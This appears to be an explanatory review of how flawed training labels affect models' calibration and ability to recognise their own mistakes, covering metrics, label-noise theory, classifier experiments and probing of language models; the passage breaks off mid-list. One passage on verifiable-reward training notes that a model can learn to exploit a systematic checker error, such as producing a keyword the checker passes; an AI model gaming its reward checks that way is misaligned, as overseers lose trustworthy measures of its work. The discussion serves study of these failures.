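# Does Training on Flawed Labels Damage a Model's Ability to Recognize Its Own Mistakes?

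## What it means for a model to know its own mistakes

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of targets. The target for a photograph might be the word "cat". The target for a chatbot's reply might be an example answer, a person's rating or the result of an automatic check. These targets are called labels, and training treats them as correct. Some labels are flawed. They may be wrong, or they may reward something other than what their makers intended, as when raters who should pick the more accurate of two answers pick the more confident one.

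Flawed labels can make a model less accurate, but whether they also make it worse at recognizing its own errors is a separate question. A model recognizes its errors to the extent that it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and either this ability or its accuracy can decline without the other. The difference matters in practice because a wrong answer with low confidence can be sent to a person for checking, whereas a wrong answer with high confidence is usually accepted without review.

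In this literature, a model "knows" its mistakes if something measurable about it (a probability, a sentence it writes, a pattern in its internal activity) differs between its right and wrong answers. This need not imply any inner awareness.

### Where labels enter training

An image classifier usually has one kind of label, a category attached to each picture, and learns to give that category a high probability. A large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, goes through several stages of training, each with a different kind of label.

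In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026), so the label is whatever token comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no statement in this text is marked true or false. A false sentence on a web page therefore serves as a target just as a true one does. In the research paper behind that post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that such text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, but their main result is that models would still make errors if it contained none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date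 in the text is correct.

Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before. The label is now the whole example answer, and training raises the probability of that answer whether it is right or wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each label is a judgment that one answer is better than another, so it reflects the rater's tastes, and the reward model applies those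 tastes to answers that no person has seen.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This removes the rater, but the rewards can still be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a checker that compares text and so rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Answer keys also contain mistakes, and a test suite can pass a broken program.

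### Random and systematic errors

How label errors are distributed matters at least as much as how many there are. Errors can be random, falling on examples by chance with no common direction, or systematic, tending in the same direction. "Symmetric noise" is the classifier literature's term for the standard kind of random error.

Suppose a dataset has a thousand photographs of cats, a fifth of them mislabelled. If a careless process scattered the wrong labels over "dog", "truck", "frog" and so on, every kind of cat photograph still has "cat" as its most common label, and the errors show up as disagreement between the labels of similar photographs. If instead the annotators labelled every long-haired cat "lynx", the labels for long-haired cats all agree, so nothing in the data marks them as mistakes. There is then no obvious reason for a network that learns these labels to be less confident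 about long-haired cats than about anything else.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) precisely distinguish random from systematic errors in RLVR in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and not on anything else about the question or answer. The checker's error rates then stay constant throughout training. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or the answer. For example, the checker might pass any answer that contains a certain keyword. Its error rates can change during training because the model can learn to produce the keyword. The model can't exploit every systematic error this way. A wrong entry in an answer key, for instance, affects one question, and the model can't spread it to others.

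### Four kinds of evidence

A classifier outputs a probability for each category, and a language model outputs one for each possible next token. These probabilities provide evidence of the model's confidence without anyone having to question it. This evidence works best when the possible answers form a short list. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), for example, divides the probability of the chosen option by the total for all permitted options. Free text is harder to assess because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them, so a low figure may reflect doubt about the wording rather than the fact.

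The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt used when measuring their probabilities. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed.

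**Stated confidence** is what a language model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly confident". Users see this evidence directly, and collecting it requires no access to the model's internals. But it can easily change with how the question is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. If all three formats measured the same quantity, they should have ranked the answers similarly, but the highest correlation between any two was 0.25, and one pair correlated slightly negatively. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had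 the option.

Much stronger models also report very high confidence in most of their answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all of its answers. In the test's standard condition, its confidence in the answers in that range averaged 98.5%, but 83% of them were right.

In **self-verification**, the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. Researchers often measure the probability the model gives to "True" relative to "False", as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does, and ignore any longer reply. This avoids the wording problem because the model chooses between the same two options however long its original answer was.

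Good self-verification shows that a model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but not how it does so. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that a model can report accurately on itself without looking inward, because wording in the prompt may give the answer away or the model may know how systems of its type tend to behave. For example, a model can doubt its answer to a hard-looking question because most models would probably get it wrong. Models also tend to favour their own work. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received confidence close to zero when the user supplied them and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

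A **truthfulness probe** examines a model's internal activations instead of its output. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, the activations carry information related to truth, which the model may not express in its output. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which a model could encode the correct answer while outputting a wrong one.

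However, a working probe may not have found truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how some early probes failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had picked up features that merely accompanied truth in their training statements. A working probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. A probe can also fail when the information is present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a second probe, trained on more varied examples, recovered the truth perfectly from the model's final layer.

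These kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions about the same model. According to *Not One Belief*, Miao and Ungar found that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one that underlies its stated confidence. A study that finds damage to stated confidence has therefore not shown damage to what the activations represent, or vice versa.

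### Calibration and discrimination

Except with most probes, this evidence is a confidence score for each answer. We might want two quite different things from these scores.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, counting larger groups for more:

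ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers. A value of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so halving them all would leave the AUROC unchanged.

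The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. All ten answers fall into a single group with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%, so the ECE is zero. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its four mistakes from its six right answers.

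Another model gives 100% confidence to each of its six right answers and 90% to each of its four wrong ones. It is overconfident, since only 60% of its answers are right, and its ECE is 0.36. Yet its AUROC is 1, and anyone who learned that "90%" from this model means "wrong" would catch every mistake. Its fault is also easier to repair than the constant model's. Relabelling its scores would fix the calibration, but no relabelling can separate the constant model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

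The constant model has the better Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.324 for the overconfident model. In a standard decomposition, the score equals squared calibration error, minus the separation that the confidence achieves, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The constant model has no calibration error and no separation, so its score is 0.24. The overconfident model has the maximum separation of 0.24, which cancels the last term and leaves its squared calibration error of 0.324.

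Real models can come close to the constant model. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, after a calibration step, with the agreement among repeated answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as much. Judging by ECE alone would therefore favor the less useful signal. All three measures also depend on the test's answer key, so a flawed test label can make a confident right answer look like a confident mistake.

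### What models could do in 2022, and what they can do now

The expectation that language models have some self-knowledge that training could damage comes largely from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The models it tested, which had up to 52 billion parameters, answered trivia, arithmetic and programming questions and then estimated the probability that a particular answer was true. Answers given a probability above 50% were far more likely to be right than the models' answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

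Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a text-completion task. Nearly all of the work also used models that had not been trained with RLHF, which itself affects calibration.

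Current models are still better at ranking problems by their chance of success than at estimating that chance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it expected to have at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before trying. It solved nine of the 87 problems that survived an audit, or 10%, while its average forecast was 62%. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have been had the model forecast 50% for every problem. The AUROC was 0.714, however, so the forecasts still carried useful information about which problems the model would solve. That estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and forecasting success on research mathematics is a harder test than checking a finished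 answer to a trivia question. On more ordinary material, GPT-6 Sol reached a higher AUROC of 0.872 in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026).

### Three questions to ask of any study

Many experiments introduce only random errors, which are easy to inject, but a model that copes with these may not cope with raters or checkers that err in a consistent direction.

Interpreting a study's result requires knowing which kind of self-knowledge it measured. A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can improve even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a change in what the model states may not involve a change in its activations.

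Without a control trained on clean labels, we cannot separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the training itself, which can be large. Xie and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on identical data. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.117 after preference training, and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. Differences in data quality cannot explain that gap.

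## Wrong labels in classifiers: underconfidence first, overconfidence after memorization

The effect of wrong labels on confidence is easiest to study in classifiers. Each example has one label from a fixed list, so an experimenter can corrupt a known share of the labels and compare the resulting network with one trained on clean labels. Some researchers found that wrong labels leave a network less confident than its accuracy warrants, while others found extreme overconfidence. The same network can show both at different stages of training.

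### What random errors do to an ideal fit

Most classifiers train by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Suppose a large set of very similar photographs carries the label "cat" 80% of the time and other labels 20% of the time. If the network has to give them all the same prediction, its average loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. An ideally fitted network therefore learns how often each label occurs among inputs of a given kind. This is true whether the labels vary because the pictures are ambiguous or because the annotators made mistakes.

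This is enough to work out the effect of random errors. Let p be the true probability that an input belongs to a certain class, K the number of classes, and r the share of labels that are wrong. When an error occurs, each of the other K − 1 classes is equally likely to replace the correct one. An input can then carry the label of our class in two ways. It may belong to the class and keep its label, which has probability (1 − r)p. Or it may belong to another class and receive this label by mistake, which has probability r(1 − p)/(K − 1). The network learns the sum:

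learned probability = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p)/(K − 1)

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the formula above, with a table of how often each true class receives each label, which can vary between inputs. That formula is the special case in which all errors are equally likely.

With ten classes and a fifth of the labels wrong, an input that certainly belongs to a class gets a learned probability of 0.80 for that class. A true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.4/9, or about 0.49. A probability of 0.10, which is what a uniform guess among ten classes would give, stays the same, and all other values move towards it.

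The order of the probabilities does not change, because the formula is a straight line in p with a positive slope. The slope is about 0.78 in this example and stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong. The network therefore still picks the most probable class, so its accuracy does not suffer. It also ranks its answers by confidence in the same order, so the AUROC is the same as with clean labels. Calibration is worse, because confidence is 20 points too low on the certain input and 11 points too low on the 60% input. Anyone who knew the error rate could invert the formula to recover the true probabilities. With two classes, the same arithmetic applies to random flips in preference data, where the label records which of two answers a rater preferred.

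An ideal fit needs unlimited data, though. Feng and colleagues prove that a label carries strictly less information about the true probabilities after passing through any real error process. A network trained on a finite number of noisy labels will therefore estimate even the shrunken probabilities less precisely, and chance errors will put some of them in the wrong order.

### Errors that lean one way

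Systematic errors can damage the ordering even with unlimited data. If an input is truly 60% likely to be A and 40% likely to be B, and annotators mislabel a fifth of all A's as B, the share of A labels falls to 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, and the share of B labels rises to 52%. An ideally fitted network then answers B with 52% confidence, although B is right only 40% of the time. Its output is the same as for an input that is truly 52% likely to be B. If the annotators had instead flipped a fifth of all labels at random, in both directions, A would have stayed ahead by 56% to 44%.

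At this error rate, the answer changes for every input whose true probability of being A is between 50% and 62.5%. The network still classifies clearer cases of A correctly. For example, an input that is certainly A gets 80% A labels. Feng and colleagues divide inputs into those where the most common noisy label matches the most probable true class and those where it does not. They point out that most earlier theory assumed that every input has one certain class. Under that assumption, the second, harmful group is empty as long as the correct label remains the most common one, so the theory misses the ambiguous inputs where systematic errors cause harm.

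The same example shows how confidence stops being useful for spotting likely mistakes. An input that is 70% likely to be A gets 56% A labels, so the network answers A with 56% confidence. An input that is 55% likely to be A gets 44% A labels and 56% B labels, so the network answers B, also with 56% confidence. The first answer is right 70% of the time and the second 45% of the time, but no single adjustment of the confidence scores can separate them. Adjusting A answers and B answers separately would help, but that requires correctly labelled examples to measure each group's accuracy.

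Stronger systematic errors show up even less in a model's confidence. If annotators label every long-haired cat "lynx", a model that fits these labels perfectly will assign "lynx" a probability of 1 for such cats.

### Experiments that found underconfidence

The simplest demonstration comes from *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), which refitted a softmax regression at 40 rates of random label error between zero and 5%. Softmax regression is a linear classifier, so it has little ability to memorize individual examples. Its confidence and accuracy both fell as the label error rate rose.

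*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) drew attention to the effect in deep networks a little later. It began with a lemma about a deliberately simple problem, in which a linear classifier is trained on unlimited labels for only two possible inputs, each with its own usual class. If a fraction p₊ of the training labels for one input is wrong, the classifier's confidence on that input is 1 − p₊. Its accuracy is 1 − p_test, where p_test is the error rate in the test labels. Confidence therefore falls below accuracy whenever the training labels are noisier than the test labels. With 30% errors in training and none in the test, the classifier would be 70% confident and always right, which agrees with the label-noise formula at p = 1.

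They then trained networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network trained on clean labels was overconfident, as deep networks usually are. When each label had a 30% chance of corruption, the network became underconfident on the test photographs. When some categories had more label errors than others, the network was underconfident on the noisier categories and overconfident on the cleaner ones. A single correction for the whole network works poorly in that case, so the researchers proposed correcting each predicted category separately.

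In another comparison, they kept every label correct and cut the data from 500 photographs per category to 50. The network became more overconfident, mostly because its accuracy fell. Wrong labels reduce the useful information in a dataset, much as a smaller dataset would, and that loss alone should make a network more overconfident. In the 30% run, the shrinking of the probabilities evidently outweighed this effect.

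Khan and Misri (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They studied Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with listed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. A language model wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages to fit chosen answers. In a second pass, the same model answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the messages for which its answer matched the intended one.

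They fine-tuned Laya on the full clean set four times, with different random seeds, and then on corrupted copies of it. In three copies, they replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers with another option chosen at random. In a fourth, they replaced 20% of the answers with the wrong option that the clean models considered most probable for that class. For instance, every mislabeled login question might be labeled a password question. This "confusable-pair" noise is systematic because the wrong labels for a given class are all the same. They left the test labels unchanged.

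| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (four runs) | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20% confusable-pair errors | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

The clean models were overconfident, and every noisy model was underconfident. The noisy models' average confidence was also close to that predicted by the formula. The clean models' average confidence, calculated by adding the overconfidence gap to their accuracy, was 93.5%. From that figure, the formula gives roughly 84%, 75% and 57% for 10%, 20% and 40% random errors, and the noisy models averaged 82%, 71% and 54%.

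ECE is a poor guide to the effect of these wrong labels. With 10% random errors, it is slightly lower than for the clean models even though the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. ECE can also be better for a worse classifier. At a 20% error rate, confusable-pair errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and random errors by 3.4, yet ECE was better with confusable-pair errors (0.089 against 0.131). Average confidence was almost the same in the two models, at about 72% and 71% respectively. The model trained on confusable-pair errors therefore made more mistakes without being less confident, and its smaller gap between confidence and accuracy comes mostly from its lower accuracy.

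An average like −7.2 points can also hide overconfidence on the inputs that matter. In the worked example above, the ideal network is underconfident on clear cases of A and overconfident on the ambiguous cases it now gets wrong. Khan and Misri's results fit this pattern, since the correct answers that noise turned into mistakes came first from the quarter of items on which the clean model had been least confident. Confusable-pair noise changed 10.0% of all decisions from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right. Some of this is ordinary variation, since two clean runs disagreed on 9.5% of decisions.

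Khan and Misri also estimated how many clean examples would have given the same accuracy as each noisy set. With 20% random errors, the 2,818 messages were equivalent to about 1,098 clean ones, and with 20% confusable-pair errors, to about 455. The estimates come from a fitted curve and one run each, so only their rough size is reliable. They give some idea of how much information wrong labels destroy even when the network still learns despite them.

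Khan and Misri attach several caveats. Each noisy condition had a single run, and a different seed might have changed the results. A more serious caveat for confidence is that Laya's training ends by fitting "temperatures", numbers that raise or lower confidence overall, on a held-back tenth of the training data, which also contained wrong labels in the noisy runs. Part of the underconfidence may therefore come from this step, and no run separates its effect from that of the earlier training on wrong labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes an adjusted calibration measure for errors in the data used to set confidence. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable partners based on the clean models' behaviour on the test messages, which could exaggerate the harm from systematic errors. They did not test a fixed but arbitrary partner, so the extra harm could come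 from the wrong labels agreeing with one another, from the partner being easy to confuse, or from both.

The study only briefly addresses whether real errors look more like the random or the systematic kind. A language model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions (48%), it chose the confusable partner, compared with the 27% expected from a random choice among the wrong options. A stricter count, which excluded all disputed items when choosing the partners, gives 11 of 33. Real errors by language models seem to lean somewhat towards the systematic kind, though 33 cases are few and the study has no human labels.

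### How a network comes to memorize wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the network treats similar inputs alike, but a large network stops doing so with enough training. The size of the correction from each training example helps explain this change. Under cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up its label's score with a strength of 1 minus the label's current probability. The push is 0.9 when that probability is 0.1, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99.

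A ten-class training set might contain a thousand cat photographs, with 800 labelled correctly and the other 200 labels scattered over the nine wrong classes, about 22 in each. At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability near 0.1, so each photograph affects the weights about equally. The photographs share features such as ears and whiskers, and 800 of them train the network to link those features to "cat", while only about 22 train it towards each wrong class. The network therefore learns to recognize cats, and for a while it classifies even the mislabelled photographs correctly. The literature review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with identifying this "early learning" in 2020.

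When the probability of "cat" reaches 0.8 for all thousand photographs, the pushes balance. The 800 correctly labelled photographs each push "cat" up by 0.2, and the 200 mislabelled ones each push it down by 0.8, so the total is 160 in each direction. The shared features then stop changing. This is the ideal fit that the label-noise formula describes, and if training stops here, the network is underconfident.

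The network can still reduce the loss by using details specific to single photographs, such as a patch of background or an odd shadow. Mislabelled photographs produce the strongest remaining pushes. The network gives the wrong label on such a photograph a probability of about 0.02, so that label gets a push of 0.98, compared with 0.2 for the correct label on a correctly labelled photograph. Further training therefore disproportionately fits the wrong labels one at a time, which is called memorization.

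Memorizing the mislabelled photographs also raises the network's confidence on other photographs. The wrong labels had held the probability of "cat" down to 0.8. Once the network handles the mislabelled photographs as exceptions, the probability for the correctly labelled ones climbs towards 1. Zhao and colleagues explain that even after the network fits every training label, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores. This leaves its answers unchanged but drives its confidence towards 100% on both training and test inputs.

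According to the same review, Tänzer and colleagues found similar stages when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to pick out names in text using noisy labels. They called the three phases fitting, settling and memorization. During memorization, the mislabelled examples moved within the model's internal representation. The settling phase seems to correspond to the balance described above.

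### Confidence after memorization

Feng and colleagues derive what happens at the end of this process. They assume that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single label drawn from its noisy distribution, and that the network has reached the lowest possible loss. The network then assigns a probability of 1 to each input's training label. Since its confidence is always 1, its ECE equals 1 minus its accuracy. Under random errors at rate r, accuracy is approximately (1 − r) times the best that any classifier could achieve.

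In the earlier example of ten classes and 20% random label errors, assume that every input has one certain class. The ideally fitted network is 80% confident and always right, while the memorizing network is 100% confident and right 80% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0.20. The ideally fitted network is underconfident, which is harmless and could be fixed by a simple rescaling. The memorizing network has an AUROC of 0.5, and no rescaling can identify which fifth of its answers is wrong.

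The theorem describes a limit that real networks approach but do not reach. Its central assumption is that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, whereas real test inputs are new and the network has to generalize from several neighbours with different labels. Confidence will then be high but below 1, and it may still partly rank correct predictions above mistakes. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE but not discrimination, so their experiments confirm the overconfidence but do not show how much of this ranking ability remains.

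The theorem also helps separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of long training. A network that memorized a perfectly labelled set would also reach a confidence of 1 and have an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. Wrong labels add to the ECE by lowering accuracy, while fitting the labels raises confidence. Khan and Misri's runs on correctly labelled data suggest how much long training alone can raise the ECE. When they trained Laya on 143 messages for 54 passes instead of the usual 4, the ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.206, while accuracy rose by 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On 564 messages, training for 20 passes instead of 4 raised the ECE from 0.053 to 0.131.

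### Why knowing the error rates does not prevent it

When random errors shrink probabilities by a known formula, "forward correction" can build that formula into training. The network estimates the true probabilities, the method converts them into the label frequencies expected after the errors, and the loss compares those frequencies with the observed labels. With unlimited data this recovers the true probabilities, and Feng and colleagues show that the ECE is then zero. When the method performs poorly in practice, researchers usually blame inaccurate estimates of the error rates.

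Feng and colleagues tested that explanation by supplying the exact error rates. They trained a standard image network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart CIFAR-10 for 800 passes through the data instead of the usual 120. Accuracy with the correction first rose above accuracy without it, most clearly on CIFAR-100, whose finer categories are more ambiguous. It then fell until it was as poor as accuracy without the correction.

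This happens because, when each input has only one label, the corrected loss is lowest if the network is certain of that label. Suppose the label is "dog", with ten classes and 20% random errors. If the network gives "dog" a probability of q, the corrected probability of seeing this label is 0.8q + 0.022(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1. The correction accounts for the possibility of error across the dataset, but it doesn't change which prediction minimizes the loss on a single photograph. Under random errors, the corrected and uncorrected networks therefore end up memorizing the same labels.

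The correction does slow the memorization of wrong labels. Suppose the network has learned the cat pattern and gives "dog" a probability of 0.5% for a mislabelled cat. Without correction, the push towards "dog" is 0.995. With correction, the target is the probability that the animal really is a dog given both the label and the network's current prediction. That is about 15%, so the push shrinks to about 0.15. Feng and colleagues call the protection an illusion because the push never disappears and enough training produces the same result. That seems a little harsh if training stops in time, because the corrected network spends longer near the ideal fit.

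Two changes did keep the networks close to the ideal. One was to hold a pretrained image encoder fixed and train only a linear classifier on top. In this setup, the correction improved both accuracy and ECE, but it improved ECE more consistently. A version that also trained on blends of pairs of images reached 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% random label errors, compared with 63.3% for ordinary forward correction. At 20% errors, however, the fixed encoder reached only 88.1%, compared with 95.6% when the researchers trained the whole network.

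The other change was to give each image several independent labels. As the number rose from one to ten, the accuracy of the corrected network approached that of a network trained only on the correctly labelled examples, and its ECE was markedly lower. With ten labels for the same photograph, a random error appears as a disagreement, and the network can't match all ten by being certain of one. Mistakes that all the annotators share would not show up this way.

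### Why the studies disagree

Differences in training length and network capacity explain most of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Zhao and colleagues noted beneath their lemma that large networks with enough training should not be underconfident. Their network trained on noisy labels had not trained long enough to fit all of them. They used the version with the best validation accuracy, which it reached after 61 passes through the data, compared with 172 for the network trained on clean labels.

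| Study | Classifier | Training | Effect of random errors on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* | Softmax regression | Refitted at each error rate | Certainty falls |
| Zhao and colleagues | Deep image network | Best version, after 61 passes | Underconfident |
| Khan and Misri | 395-million-parameter text encoder | 4 passes, 160 updates | Underconfident |
| Feng and colleagues | Deep image network | 800 passes | Overconfident |

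Laya shows that a network's large size is not enough to make it overconfident. It has far more parameters than training messages and could presumably have memorized them all, but it was underconfident after 160 updates. Khan and Misri did not measure how well it fitted the corrupted labels, so that it didn't memorize them is an inference from its short training and underconfidence. The studies also differ in data, architecture and error rate. A single experiment that varied training length and capacity while tracking calibration and discrimination would be stronger evidence than this comparison between papers.

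As a network moves from underconfidence to overconfidence, its average confidence must at some point match its average accuracy. It will then look well calibrated overall, though it is probably too confident in some answers and too cautious in others. A low ECE after training on noisy labels is therefore weak evidence of good calibration unless we also know how far memorization has gone.

Training only part of a model does not always protect it from wrong labels as well as the image experiments might suggest. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which methods that train only a small number of added parameters withstood 20–60% wrong labels better than full fine-tuning, apparently because they have less capacity to memorize. In the paper's own experiments on classifying reviews as positive or negative, however, the small model Qwen2 fell from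 94.4% to 57.7% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, even though it was trained with such a method. The larger Llama-2, trained with the same kind of method, fell only to 85.1%. These figures measure only accuracy, but they suggest that a small set of trainable parameters can still be enough to absorb many mistakes.

"Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning" proposes that wrong labels make networks overconfident, but it should carry no weight as evidence. An AI system that automates research wrote it, and it appears in the report on that system, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the system did the work on each of its three submitted papers, from the idea to the manuscript, without human modification, although people chose which outputs to submit. Reviewers rejected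 the label-noise paper at a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. Machine authorship would not by itself disqualify a result, and AI systems have since produced far more significant research. But this system was an early one, and its developers list faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among its common failures. The case for overconfidence after memorization is well supported without this paper.

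### Telling mistakes from unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on cats and dogs will sometimes receive a photograph of a teapot. Neither class is right, so ideally its output would mark the input as unfamiliar, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Most methods compute a score from a trained classifier's outputs or internal features and flag inputs whose scores look unlike those of the training classes. This task differs from ranking the classifier's answers by how likely they are to be correct, and wrong labels seem to harm it in a way that accuracy figures do not show.

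In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, across several datasets, types of label error and architectures. The methods were poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had misclassified.

Some of that confusion would exist even with perfect labels, since a classifier tends to make mistakes on unusual images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) accounts for this by comparing networks trained on noisy labels with clean-label baselines. The noisy labels themselves made misclassified familiar images harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this to a loss of class-specific features, which leaves misclassified images in the regions between classes, where unfamiliar images also tend to fall.

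Giving mistakes and unfamiliar inputs the same low scores may do little harm if a person checks every low-scoring input. It matters more when the two call for different responses. For example, a hospital might want to send a doubtful scan of a known disease to a specialist but reject a scan of the wrong part of the body.

According to *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), methods that improve classification despite label noise are largely ineffective at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They aim to correct the probabilities among the known classes, whereas detection depends on features that separate those classes from everything else. A network can therefore recover most of its accuracy after noisy training and still be poor at recognizing inputs it was never trained to classify.

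## Language models taught wrong answers: what they say and what they still represent

A classifier trained from scratch learns its categories only from the labels, but a language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining before it is fine-tuned on example answers. If one of those answers puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, it contradicts something the model could previously get right. Fine-tuning on that answer raises the probability of "Madrid". The model may stop representing Paris as the correct answer, or it may keep that representation and write "Madrid" anyway. In the second case, the model's internal representations could still reveal the mistake.

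### Training on increasingly wrong answers

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using questions about school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers produced the flawed labels by prompting the model to write fluent, confident wrong answers, then rewrite each one three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini scored the wrongness of every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. In one trivia example, written by a smaller Qwen model, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at level one, in London at level three, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level five. The levels are only rough, since London is not clearly more wrong than Madrid.

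The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level in each domain, and further copies on correct answers as controls. They removed the prompts that had asked for wrong answers, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They then took three measurements on new questions from the same domains:

- For open answers, they let the model reply freely and scored how wrong the reply was.
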